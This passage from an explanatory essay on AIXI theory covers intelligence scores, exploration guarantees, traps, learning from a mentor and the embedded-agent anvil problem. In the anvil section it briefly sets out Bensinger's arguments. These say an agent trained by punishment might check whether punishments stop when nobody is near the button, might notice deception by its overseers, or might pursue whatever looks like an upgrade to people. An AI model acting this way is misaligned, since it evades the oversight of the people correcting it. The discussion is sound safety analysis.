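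If the reference machine gives each environment the same complexity as its dual, an agent's score is the negative of its dual's. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so it scores 0. If an agent always pulls the left lever, for example, every environment that rewards this has an equally weighted dual that punishes it. An agent that does nothing also scores 0, whereas AIXI built on the same machine scores above 0.

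Given a suitable encoding of environments, any machine can be made symmetric by adding one bit to the start of each program that specifies whether to reverse the rewards. Since this works for any machine, requiring symmetry barely narrows the choice of machine.

A small change to heaven and hell is enough to satisfy the requirement. Suppose an environment first gives a reward of 0.01, then 0.99 for action α or −0.99 for action β. Its dual first gives −0.01, then −0.99 for α or 0.99 for β. If each of these two environments has nearly half the total weight, an agent that chooses α after the positive first reward and β after the negative one scores about 0.99. An agent that does the reverse scores about −0.99, however capable it is elsewhere, and agents that ignore rewards score 0, as required. Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric machine in which a contrived environment and its dual dominate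 in much the same way, though they use it to show that no program can always determine whether an agent's score is positive or negative.

They also show how to make a machine treat all action names the same, so that no test can favor α just because of its name. A tester could respond with an environment that rewards agents for repeating their previous action.

A negative score can also be a sign of ability. A student who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test probably knows the material, and an agent that reliably collects punishments would be useful to anyone who reversed its rewards. Alexander and Hutter therefore consider the score's absolute value an equally valid measure. It measures the ability to push rewards consistently to either extreme, whereas the ordinary score measures performance.

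### Practical tests

Legg and Veness turned the formula into a test that runs on a computer. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. Short programs come up more often by chance, so the random sampling applies the formula's weighting. They discarded programs that ran for too long and used the extra bit that reverses rewards.

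On runs of 100,000 steps, the random agent scored 0, as it should. The other agents, from lowest score to highest, were one that only tracks the average reward for each action, three increasingly sophisticated versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, the approximation from Case 1. Legg and Veness had expected this order. On shorter runs, MC-AIXI lost its lead because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn.

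The ranking stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape or the order in which it output observations and rewards, but these were all minor variations of BF. They called dependence on the machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure, and described their result as a single data point. It is still encouraging that the first machine they tried gave a sensible ranking, since this suggests that bad machines aren't easy to choose by accident. But they judged the ranking by whether it matched their own opinion of the agents, so the test can't settle a dispute between people with different opinions.

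Even a natural machine puts most of the weight on simple environments. In the BF test, almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost completely on environments of complexity up to about 100, although almost all environments are more complex. It proposes comparing agents directly instead of giving each a number.

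Other researchers keep the weighted average but use different weights. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* suggests giving more weight to environments that are quick to compute. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which studies how much intelligence a system gets from its energy, replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks. Each task has a difficulty weight and a performance score from 0 to 1. Anyone can calculate the result and see the chosen tasks and weights.

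*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses language models as reference machines. The test asks an AI system to continue a sequence such as Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, which can be generated by the short prompt "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". A question's difficulty depends on how improbable the best prompt is under the reference model, given the sequence, and on how many steps the model needs to run that prompt. A question is valid only if every other pattern of similar complexity gives the same continuation. This rule should also remove some questions whose answers would change with a slightly different reference machine.

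Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models. Their scores fell as the calculated difficulty of the questions rose (correlation −0.79) and broadly agreed with an independent index of AI capabilities (0.76). The test deliberately uses human culture as its standard of simplicity, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that was in no way centered on humans. It also covers only prediction. Legg and Veness had criticized an earlier version from the 1990s for this, because an agent that only continues sequences never has to decide whether to explore.

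### The score as a relative measure

Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the machine could be useful. For example, someone measuring chess skill could choose a machine on which chess-related environments have short programs. Legg and Veness thought the best complex machine would resemble the real world, so that each challenge would be about as likely in the test as in life. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Peter Sunehag and Hutter studied how to improve on an initial machine by giving useful programs shorter codes. All these approaches require somebody to decide what is useful or realistic, but they open that decision to criticism.

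Genewein and colleagues use the score to describe progress from human-level AI to superintelligence, with AIXI at the end of the scale. They call this use "not literal" and calculate no scores. Their working definitions instead compare AI with people. Human-level AI roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, while a superintelligence would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. Because these definitions don't use the formula, rigged machines don't affect them.

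Their brief discussion of the choice of machine doesn't address Leike and Hutter's rigging results. They suggest making up for a poor choice with more data, which could give an agent better beliefs but doesn't determine which machine should define the score. The invariance theorem doesn't protect the score either, because ten extra bits are enough for heaven and hell.

### What an objective comparison would need

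No ranking of policies holds on every universal machine. If two policies ever act differently after the same history, a tester can build an environment that produces that history and then gives one policy maximum reward forever and the other minimum reward forever. The tester can put either policy ahead by choosing which one to reward and using a universal machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight.

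Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome judging decisions across many environments but know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely. They say that nearly all researchers agree on eliminating any option that another option matches in every possible case and beats in at least one. This rule doesn't require weighting the environments, but it eliminates no policies, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

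Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, blames the problem on treating software as separate from the machine that interprets it. He proposes replacing simplicity with "weakness", which means choosing the rule that fits the examples while ruling out the fewest possibilities. He proves that this generalizes best if all tasks are equally likely. But the list of tasks depends on the vocabulary chosen to describe the world, so his measure also depends on a choice made in advance.

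An objective comparison therefore needs a reason, independent of the agents under test, for counting some environments more than others. A test of household robots, for example, could base its weights on a record of what happens in real homes. If several sets of weights are equally defensible, the tester can report only the rankings that hold under all of them and leave the other agents unranked. Agreeing on one standard machine, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* proposes, would make different laboratories' scores comparable, but it wouldn't show that the scores measure intelligence.

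For that, the score has to predict something else. Psychologists trust IQ tests partly because the results predict how well people later do in school. The agreement between Hernández-Orallo's test and the separate capability index provides similar evidence for a test of prediction. A score for agents that act would have to pass a similar check against tasks that weren't used to choose its reference machine.

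## Case 4: a lever that AIXI never tries

AIXI can pull the worse of two levers forever, even with an ordinary prior and no danger to avoid. In the lever example, the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 whichever program is true, while the right lever gives 0 under program A and 1 under program B. Suppose A has probability 4/5 and B 1/5, and each reward counts for 70% as much as the one before it.

On a scale where 1 means a reward of 1 at every step, pulling left forever is worth 0.5. If the agent pulls right first and A is true, it gets nothing once and then returns to the left lever, which is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If B is true, it gets 1 forever. Trying the right lever is therefore worth

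$$\tfrac{4}{5} \times 0.35 + \tfrac{1}{5} \times 1 = 0.48$$

This is slightly less than 0.5, so AIXI pulls left. As in Case 2, the reward doesn't change the programs' probabilities, so AIXI faces the same choice at the next step and pulls left forever. If B is true, AIXI never finds out and gets half the reward it could have had.

In Case 2, an agent with a finite lifetime tried the right lever if it had more than four pulls left, because the odds against B were 4 to 1. Here the agent lives forever, but with a discount factor of 0.7, all its future pulls together count for only 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 pulls. This total doesn't grow as the agent ages. With a discount factor above 0.75, the total exceeds four and the agent tries the right lever immediately.

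As Genewein and colleagues note, AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough, which can be far from certain. In this example it never explores at all, although it assigns a one-in-five chance to the other lever giving twice the reward. The choice is Bayes-optimal because the agent cares so little about the future that trying the other lever isn't worth the risk. But Bayes-optimality depends on the agent's beliefs and preferences, so it doesn't establish that the agent does well in the actual world. Researchers have proposed several guarantees to address that question.

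### Guarantees that AIXI has

The guarantee that survives best is on-policy convergence, the theorem from Case 2 about AIXI's predictions of its own reward. For AIXI's policy π in the true environment μ, it can be written as

$$V_\xi^\pi(h_t) - V_\mu^\pi(h_t) \to 0$$

Here *h<sub>t</sub>* is the history up to step *t*, and the convergence holds with probability 1. The proof treats the agent and its environment as a single process that an outside observer predicts. This is ordinary sequence prediction, where Bayesian methods are known to work. In the lever example, AIXI expects 0.5 and gets 0.5, so its predictions are perfect from the start, but the theorem doesn't cover the lever AIXI never pulls.

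Pareto optimality compares a policy with its rivals in every environment at once. With only programs A and B to consider, it is a useful test:

| Policy | Value if A is true | Value if B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right once, then the better lever | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Always right | 0.00 | 1.00 |

"Always right" fails the test, because trying the right lever once does better under A and equally well under B. But the test becomes useless when the class contains all computable environments, because then "always right" has what Leike and Hutter call a buddy environment. This environment gives 0 for the first pull of either lever. From the second pull on, it gives 1 forever if that pull is on the right lever and 0 forever if it is on the left. "Always right" is worth 0.7 there, while the rival policy switches to the left lever after the first 0 and gets nothing.

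The construction at the end of Case 3 gives any policy a buddy environment against any rival, even if neither is computable, so no rival can match a policy everywhere and beat it somewhere. Leike and Hutter add that buddy environments have finitely many states, so restricting the class to finite-state environments doesn't help. AIXI's maximum Legg–Hutter score is no better a guarantee, because it depends on the reference machine.

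Self-optimization is more demanding. It requires the gap between a policy's expected reward and the best achievable to shrink to zero in every environment of a class. Under the definition in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), this must hold even if somebody else chose all the earlier actions. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy is self-optimizing for a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is too.

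The Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest average shortfall under its current beliefs. If another policy's shortfall shrinks to zero in every environment, so does this average. The shortfall in the true environment can't exceed the average divided by that environment's current probability. Almost surely, that probability stays above some positive number, so the shortfall shrinks to zero too.

Suppose an operator pulls each lever once before handing over control. AIXI then knows which program is true and acts perfectly. But if the operator pulls only the left lever, no policy can be self-optimizing even for A and B alone, because staying with the left lever falls short by 0.5 under B and trying the right one falls short by 0.15 under A. The class of all computable environments includes A and B and many worse pairs. No policy is self-optimizing for that class, so Hutter's theorem, though correct,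 doesn't apply.

### Asymptotic optimality

A weaker requirement lets the agent choose its own actions from the start and asks only that it do well eventually. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall goes to zero in every environment of the class:

$$V_\mu^*(h_t) - V_\mu^\pi(h_t) \to 0$$

*V*\* is the best achievable value from the agent's current position. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap between *V*\* and the value of the agent's own policy, averaged over all steps so far, goes to zero.

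For example, suppose A is true and an agent pulls the right lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the left lever otherwise. By step 1,000 it has made ten bad pulls, and their share of all pulls keeps shrinking. The average shortfall therefore goes to zero, so the agent meets the weak requirement in this environment. It fails the strong one because at each bad pull it is still 0.15 below the best achievable value.

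Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 and published a follow-up in 2013 on agents with computable horizons. According to Lattimore and Hutter, he showed that AIXI eventually stops exploring, and that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can be even weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. They found the result surprising because researchers usually assume that Bayesian agents explore in a principled way.

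*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of a Bayesian agent that explores and then stops. Restated in terms of levers, the example has a left lever that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a right lever that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the right lever will never give a reward, 1/4 that it gives 1 from the first step, and 1/4 spread over all later starting points. Its discount factor is 0.9.

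Trying the right lever at the first step is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875. This beats 0.5, so the agent has reason to explore early in its life. Now suppose that it pulls right at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the lever will never pay rises to 102/103. Another try, however much later, is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455$$

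so the agent never pulls right again. If the lever starts paying at step 200, the agent loses half its potential reward from then on.

### Why exploring at random makes a difference

Lattimore and Hutter proved that if the discount function is computable, no deterministic policy, whether AIXI's or a cleverer agent's, can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

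A simplified version of their proof uses the levers again. Suppose A is the true environment. Each pull of the right lever puts the agent 0.15 below the best achievable value, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must stop pulling it after some step *T*. Now suppose a second environment is identical to A until step *T*, but its right lever gives a reward of 1 from then on. The agent's experience there is the same, so it behaves the same way and gets 0.5 forever instead of 1, which isn't optimal. The full proof replaces the single pull with a long run of pulls, so that the result also covers agents for which one bad pull matters less and less as they age.

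Lattimore and Hutter also used an environment that runs the agent's own program, like the one in Case 1, to show that no computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. An incomputable policy can meet the weak requirement for agents that discount in the usual way, but for some other discount functions no policy can. In their example, an agent at step 1,000 puts half of the total weight on what happens after step 2,000, and at step 2,000 it puts half on what happens after step 4,000. To check whether a long spell on an apparently worse lever would bring more reward, this agent would have to keep devoting a fixed share of its life to such spells, and the lost reward would never average out. This result counts against Hutter's compromise of a horizon proportional to the agent's age.

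BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in his 2013 thesis, adds exploration to AIXI. It calculates how much its beliefs can be expected to change under the most informative course of action. If this exceeds a threshold, which falls over time, BayesExp explores for about as long as its horizon. Otherwise it acts as AIXI would. In the lever example, one pull of the right lever would resolve about 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so BayesExp pulls it once the threshold falls below that. If its prior has finite entropy, it has only a finite amount to learn, and its bursts of exploration become rarer. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, whatever the reference machine.

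Thompson sampling also meets the weak requirement. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. Each time, it has a one-in-five chance of picking B and pulling the right lever, so the chance that it has never pulled that lever after ten picks is about 11%.

In 2015 Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, introduced an agent that achieves it, called Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner). Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, each chosen to teach it as much as possible. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take that expedition's next step, but it never commits to finishing one. With the settings from the paper's experiments, Inq would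 have at least a 50% chance of pulling the right lever on its first step.

The two theorems are compatible because they concern different kinds of policy:

| | Lattimore and Hutter, 2011 | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Deterministic | May choose actions at random |
| Environments | All deterministic computable ones | All computable ones, including random ones |
| Discounting | Any computable discount function | The horizon must stay bounded |
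| Result | No policy is strongly asymptotically optimal | Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal |

Inq succeeds in all the environments that the 2011 theorem covers because it chooses randomly. An agent that explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t* will almost surely explore infinitely often, even though its probability of exploring at each step goes to zero. The impossibility proof needs a step *T* after which the agent is certain never to pull the right lever, and for this agent no such step exists. Inq's guarantee requires the true environment to be computable and the prior to have finite entropy. Inq is incomputable, and its inventors suspect that no agent whose horizon grows without limit could do as well.

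Kim and Lee show that much simpler exploration is enough for an agent that only has to be close to optimal. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the reward that will follow each action without modeling the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction but keeps a small, constant probability of acting at random. To end up within 0.1 of the best achievable value with a discount factor of 0.7, it needs to act at random on no more than 3 steps in 1,000. The proof requires the agent's hypotheses to include the true relation between its actions and its later rewards, a relation that depends on the agent's own policy. Unlike AIXI, AIQI isn't necessarily self-optimizing when some other policy is, so it may fail to make good use of a history that somebody else produced.

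### Experiments in small mazes

All these guarantees hold only in the limit, so an agent may perform badly for a very long time before they take effect. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter compared approximations of several of these agents using AIXIjs, a program they wrote for the purpose.

The agents moved around a 10 × 10 maze and could see only whether the neighboring squares were walls. One square contained a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step. Walking over an empty square carried a penalty of 1, and bumping into a wall carried a penalty of 10. The agents looked six steps ahead, sampled 600 possible futures for each decision and used a discount factor of 0.99. Aslanides and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs.

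The approximation of AIXI effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps. How much of the maze it had seen by then depended on its hypotheses. An agent that knew the layout and was unsure only of the dispenser's location explored less and collected less reward than one that also had to learn the layout. In a larger maze with several dispensers, AIXI settled for a poor one and never found a better one.

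Thompson sampling has a better guarantee than AIXI but usually earned less reward. It would pick a square where the dispenser might be, go there and wait, which is a slow way to search. If the square was more than six steps away, the agent couldn't plan a route to it. The gap narrowed when both agents had the same computing time and looked ten steps ahead. When Inq's inventors ran similar tests in 2019, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling in small mazes and beat Thompson sampling in larger ones.

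These experiments are a weak test of the theory. The agents chose among a limited set of mazes instead of all computable worlds, and much of the difference between them came from their short planning horizon. The mazes also had no traps, so the agents lost only time by exploring.

### Mistakes that an agent can't undo

In one possible world, the first pull of one lever leads to heaven and the first pull of the other leads to hell, like the two actions in Case 3. In a twin world, the levers are swapped. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence about which world it is in, and nothing it learns afterwards can help. If it tosses a coin, its expected value is 0.5 in each world, but no agent can be sure of success in both. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

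Regret is the difference between the reward an agent collects and the reward the best policy would have collected from the start. In worlds where every mistake is recoverable, researchers commonly prove that a good learner's average regret per step goes to zero. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that traps make this guarantee impossible even for a finite class of environments, and the twin worlds show that two environments are enough.

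Asymptotic optimality doesn't address the problem, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current position. In hell all actions are equally bad, so any agent there is acting optimally. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged this in 2011. The paper on Inq also mentions an agent that destroys itself on the first step and is asymptotically optimal from then on.

In their 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues go further and argue that asymptotic optimality leads agents into such traps. They first prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try everything. Suppose an agent repeatedly has the chance to do something, such as jump off a cliff, but does it only five times in its life. There is a computable world identical to the agent's own, except that the sixth jump leads to maximum reward forever. The agent would never discover this, so it wouldn't be asymptotically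 optimal in that world. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep jumping, however badly the first five jumps went.

If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most about 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is less than 1 in 20,000. Eventually, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They admit that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer come to harm. A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

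The theorem assumes that the true world doesn't offer nearly maximum reward forever, since an agent that had found such reward would have no reason to explore further. But Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even without this assumption. Leike and Hutter had already noticed that BayesExp must take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to lose reward or be dangerous.

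This makes AIXI's reluctance to explore look more sensible. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity. Cohen and colleagues think an agent may be behaving reasonably when it decides that further exploration isn't worth the risk. However, AIXI's caution is only as good as its prior. AIXI avoided the right lever in the first example even though it was harmless, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI avoid almost any action.

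### Learning from a mentor

People learn that cliffs are dangerous from warnings rather than by jumping off, and several researchers have given agents a similar source of information. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and the probability that it defers goes to zero.

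They tested Mentee in 10 × 10 mazes with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps. The other agents explored until they fell into a trap.

Mentee's guarantee has two gaps. It compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's current position, so an agent that has fallen into a trap by itself can still satisfy it. The mentor may also have nothing useful to teach. If the mentor always pulls the left lever, Mentee can keep getting a reward of 0.5 forever in a world where the right lever gives 1.

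*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* closes both gaps, but only for finitely many possible environments, each with finitely many states. It measures regret from the start, so falling into a trap counts as a loss. The agent can do better than its mentor and approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. A mentor who never touches the right lever doesn't meet this condition.

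Plaut and colleagues remove the limit on the number of states, since a real agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. Their agent remembers situations in which the mentor has shown it what to do. Before it takes an action, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took that action. If it finds none that is close enough, it asks for help and does what the mentor does. In the Heaven or Hell problem it asks before its first pull, so it ends up wherever the mentor would have.

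The agent's average regret per step, compared with the mentor from the start, provably goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. The proof mainly assumes that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent must also be able to recognize similar situations, which may be hard. Ignoring the other factors in the bound, an agent that runs for a million steps may still ask for help about 32,000 times if situations differ along one dimension, and more than 500,000 times if they differ along ten.

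### A reasonable guarantee to ask for

Because of the twin worlds, it is unreasonable to require an agent to succeed in every computable world. Requiring asymptotic optimality in all of them is possible but unwise, since the agent would have to keep risking its own destruction. A better requirement would count losses from the agent's first step onward and would depend on whether the agent can recover from mistakes.

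In worlds where recovery is possible, the theory should guarantee that an agent's regret, the amount it loses by having to learn, goes to zero as its discount factor approaches 1. If A and B are the only hypotheses, the Bayes-optimal agent meets this requirement. With a discount factor of 0.99, it tries the right lever immediately, losing 0.005 if A is true and nothing if B is true. The agent failed at 0.7 because it was too impatient, and a designer who cares about the long run should build a more patient one.

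The same holds for any class of environments in which some policy's regret goes to zero in this way, by the argument behind Hutter's self-optimization theorem. But AIXI's hypotheses include every computable world, and some of these worlds contain traps. Even if the actual world is harmless, the fear of hell from Case 2 can stop AIXI from exploring, however patient it is. AIXI's universality therefore deprives it of a guarantee that a Bayesian agent with fewer hypotheses could have.

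Where mistakes may be permanent, a theory can still guarantee that the agent will do about as well as a mentor from the start while asking for less and less help. AIXI's equation includes no mentor, and its environment need not contain one. To guarantee this, the theory would have to specify whom the agent can ask and what that person is assumed to know.

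## Case 5: an agent whose hardware is part of the world

In the anvil problem, AIXI controls a robot from a computer in the same room. No real computer can run AIXI, so suppose this one either has impossible hardware or runs a very good approximation. An anvil hangs over the computer, and the robot can reach the rope that holds it. If the robot cuts the rope, the anvil crushes the computer and AIXI never acts again. Critics think AIXI might cut the rope just to see what happens, because none of its hypotheses describes what the anvil would do to AIXI itself.

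### Where the equation separates the agent from the world

AIXI's definition assumes that the agent is outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Researchers call this assumption Cartesian separation, after René Descartes's similar view that the mind is separate from the physical world but interacts with it.

The assumption enters the equation in two places. One is the condition under the last sum:

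$$U(q,\ a_1..a_m) = o_1r_1..o_mr_m$$

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program *q* that takes actions as input and outputs only percepts, so none of them can represent a falling anvil changing how AIXI computes its next action. AIXI also plans by taking a maximum over each future action. When it plans ten steps ahead, it therefore assumes that it will choose the best action at every step, whatever has happened to its computer by then.

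The programs can still describe a lot of physical damage. In one program, the command for the robot's left arm moves the right arm after an accident, and vice versa. In another, the camera image goes black and the reward drops to 0 forever. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable change in what its actions do or what its sensors report. Some specialists therefore see no problem, since a black image and the lowest reward forever are as bad for AIXI as death.

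Whether AIXI cuts the rope then depends on its prior. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.5 at every step, and three programs fit its history so far. They differ only in what happens after the rope is cut: "Same" keeps giving 0.5, "Dark" gives 0 forever and "Jackpot" gives 1 forever. If Dark is two bits longer than Same and Jackpot is three bits longer, their probabilities are about 73% for Same, 18% for Dark and 9% for Jackpot. The expected reward per step after cutting the rope is 0.73 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 1 ≈ 0.45, which is less than 0.5, so AIXI leaves the rope alone. If Dark and Jackpot swap lengths, the expected reward rises to about 0.55, and AIXI cuts the rope.

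Suppose, more realistically, that AIXI's best program simulates the whole room. It reads the percepts from the wire from the camera to the computer, and puts AIXI's actions on the wire from the computer to the motors. This program can predict that smashing the camera will darken the image and that smashing the motors will make AIXI's actions useless. But it gets the actions from outside the simulation, so they keep arriving even if the simulated computer is destroyed. If AIXI believed this program, it would protect its camera and motors but treat its processor like any other object in the room.

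A program could instead let the simulated computer drive the motors and ignore the actions that AIXI supplies. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that AIXI would come to favor such programs, conclude that its choices have no effect and behave erratically. Wyeth answers that every program already receives the actions as input, while simulating the computer that produces them takes extra bits. He adds that hypotheses in which AIXI's choices don't matter should give every action the same value, so they would not affect its decision.

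### Pain, near misses and teachers

Bensinger (2014) sets out the objection as a dialogue in *The Problem with AIXI*. One speaker presents Yudkowsky's arguments and some of Bensinger's own, and an invented character called Xia defends AIXI.

Xia first suggests giving AIXI a way to sense its own hardware, such as a scanner that reports the state of each transistor. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's output, but would still assume that its later actions come from an undamaged calculation based on undamaged memories.

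Xia next suggests using pain to teach AIXI to avoid danger. A person could lower the reward whenever the robot reaches for the rope, and AIXI would learn to stay away without understanding why. Engineers could also stage near misses, for example by holding a magnet to one component so that AIXI notices its right arm slowing down. After feeling pain as it approached eight dangerous things, AIXI should be very good at recognizing a ninth.

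Bensinger has several objections to this training:

- Some dangers give no warning. Punishing a robot for going near cliffs works if its job is to cure cancer, but not if its job is to rescue climbers.
- AIXI learns what its teachers consider dangerous. If it expects them to overlook an unusual threat, it expects no punishment and has no reason to avoid the threat.
- Small punishments may not outweigh the possibility of a large reward at the bottom of the cliff. A punishment big enough to rule out any such gamble might dominate everything else AIXI does.
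- AIXI may notice that punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button, and test what happens when nobody is there.
- If tampering with its memory makes AIXI forget the tampering, it can't learn from the experience.

The objection about teachers is the most serious, because nobody can stage a danger that nobody has foreseen. The other objections depend on the details. In Case 4, an agent with a mentor learned to avoid permanent traps without first falling into one, and a designer could give AIXI a similar mentor.

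Xia also proposes placing AIXI in a simulated hell before it starts work, so that it expects to return there if its body is destroyed. Bensinger doubts that this false belief would stay contained. If AIXI never tested it out of fear, it might come to fear harmless actions too, and if AIXI tested related predictions, it might discover the deception.

Both sides appeal to human experience. Hutter has told Wyeth that AIXI would not drop an anvil on itself, because people believed in immaterial souls for thousands of years and mostly got along fine. Bensinger argues that some better design must be possible, since people don't drop anvils on their own heads. But people who can't feel pain may walk on an injured foot until it becomes infected and has to be amputated, or jump off a roof to impress their friends. Human caution seems to depend partly on pain, which is the kind of training signal that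 Xia recommends. This weakens Bensinger's argument, and also Hutter's unless AIXI has a similar signal.

People also learn from what happens to others. Someone who sees a falling rock kill a stranger concludes that rocks are dangerous to people in general. Bensinger argues that AIXI can't make this inference, because it has no hypothesis in which it is the same kind of thing as the agents it observes. A commenter suggested a test using several copies of AIXI*tl*, the version with limits on program length and running time. The copies would have mirrors and cables for reading each other's percepts. If an anvil fell on one of them, the others would read garbage from its cable. The shortest program that explained a copy's own percepts and those of the others might treat all the machines alike, and the copy would then expect garbage if an anvil hit it too. This could teach AIXI*tl* what an anvil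 does to its percepts, but it would still assume that it could choose its actions perfectly afterwards.

### An AIXI that recalculates its past choices

Suppose engineers put an electrode in AIXI's processor. AIXI chooses the left lever, but the electrode changes the output, so the robot pulls the right lever and the reward is 0. What AIXI learns depends on how it should interpret a history that contains actions it would not have chosen, which its usual definition doesn't specify.

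The standard approach treats the recorded actions as given. AIXI is then like someone who takes over a video game from a clumsy friend. The friend's bad moves are evidence about the game, but not about the new player's hands. AIXI learns that the right lever gave 0 but learns nothing about the electrode.

Wyeth's series *AIXI Agent foundations* modifies AIXI for this case. The modified agent ignores the record of its actions. Instead, at every step, it uses its percepts to recalculate what it would have chosen at each earlier step. In the example, it calculates that it chose the left lever, but its camera shows the robot's arm pulling the right one. A program in which the electrode swaps the levers explains the mismatch, so that program gains probability.

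Wyeth proves a theorem about this agent. Let *f* be a computable rule that corrupts actions, and let μ<sub>*f*</sub> be the environment μ with the corruption built into it. Then

$$V_\mu^{f \circ \pi_{\text{off}}} = V_{\mu_f}^{\text{AIXI}}$$

The left side is the modified agent's expected reward in μ when *f* corrupts its actions, and the right side is an undamaged AIXI's expected reward in μ<sub>*f*</sub>. They are equal because the modified agent never looks at its recorded actions, so it doesn't matter whether the corruption happens inside or outside the processor. Since μ<sub>*f*</sub> is an ordinary environment, AIXI can learn about it as it would any other.

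Wyeth expects that harmless experiments of this kind would teach the agent to avoid the anvil. It would learn that the corruption follows the physics of its chip, and would infer that crushing the chip would probably corrupt its actions permanently and might end its reward forever. This last step is an informal argument that assumes the computer runs a very good approximation of AIXI.

The theorem also covers only corrupted actions. The agent needs an accurate memory of its percepts to recalculate its choices, and an anvil would destroy that memory too. Bensinger's example, in which AIXI forgets the tampering, is therefore still unsolved. Since the theorem only equates the modified agent's reward with AIXI's reward in another environment, the agent inherits AIXI's other weaknesses, including its tendency to stop exploring too early.

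### Whether learned caution is enough

AIXI might avoid every anvil and still be wrong about what anvils do. A child who has never seen a heavy object fall may make the same mistake, but only for lack of experience. AIXI has no hypothesis in which an anvil destroys the hardware it runs on, and experience can't add one. Experience can only lead AIXI to favor another hypothesis that produces the same behavior, such as one in which the rewards stop.

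The substitute may be good enough for damage, but it works less well for improvements. Suppose the robot could install a second processor that would let an approximation of AIXI make better decisions. AIXI's equation assumes that all its later decisions will already be the best possible, so the processor has no value in its plans. Bensinger points out that people could reward the robot for apparent upgrades, but then it would pursue whatever looks like an upgrade to them. Wyeth thinks the modified agent might come to regard its earlier, poorer decisions as corrupted and conclude that more computing power reduces corruption, but he has not been able to prove it.

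Computation can also affect the world directly. A processor that works harder gives off more heat, and someone may be able to inspect the program it runs. In *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, Soares considers an agent that must negotiate with a mind reader who can see its code. A person could visibly change how they think to prove that they will keep a promise. AIXI*tl* can't do this on purpose, because in its hypotheses only its actions affect the environment. Connecting its output to its own source code would give it a way to do so, but the resulting agent would no longer be AIXI*tl*. A commenter replied that it would be AIXI*tl* for at least one step, though it would probably replace itself with something useless because it doesn't understand self-modification.

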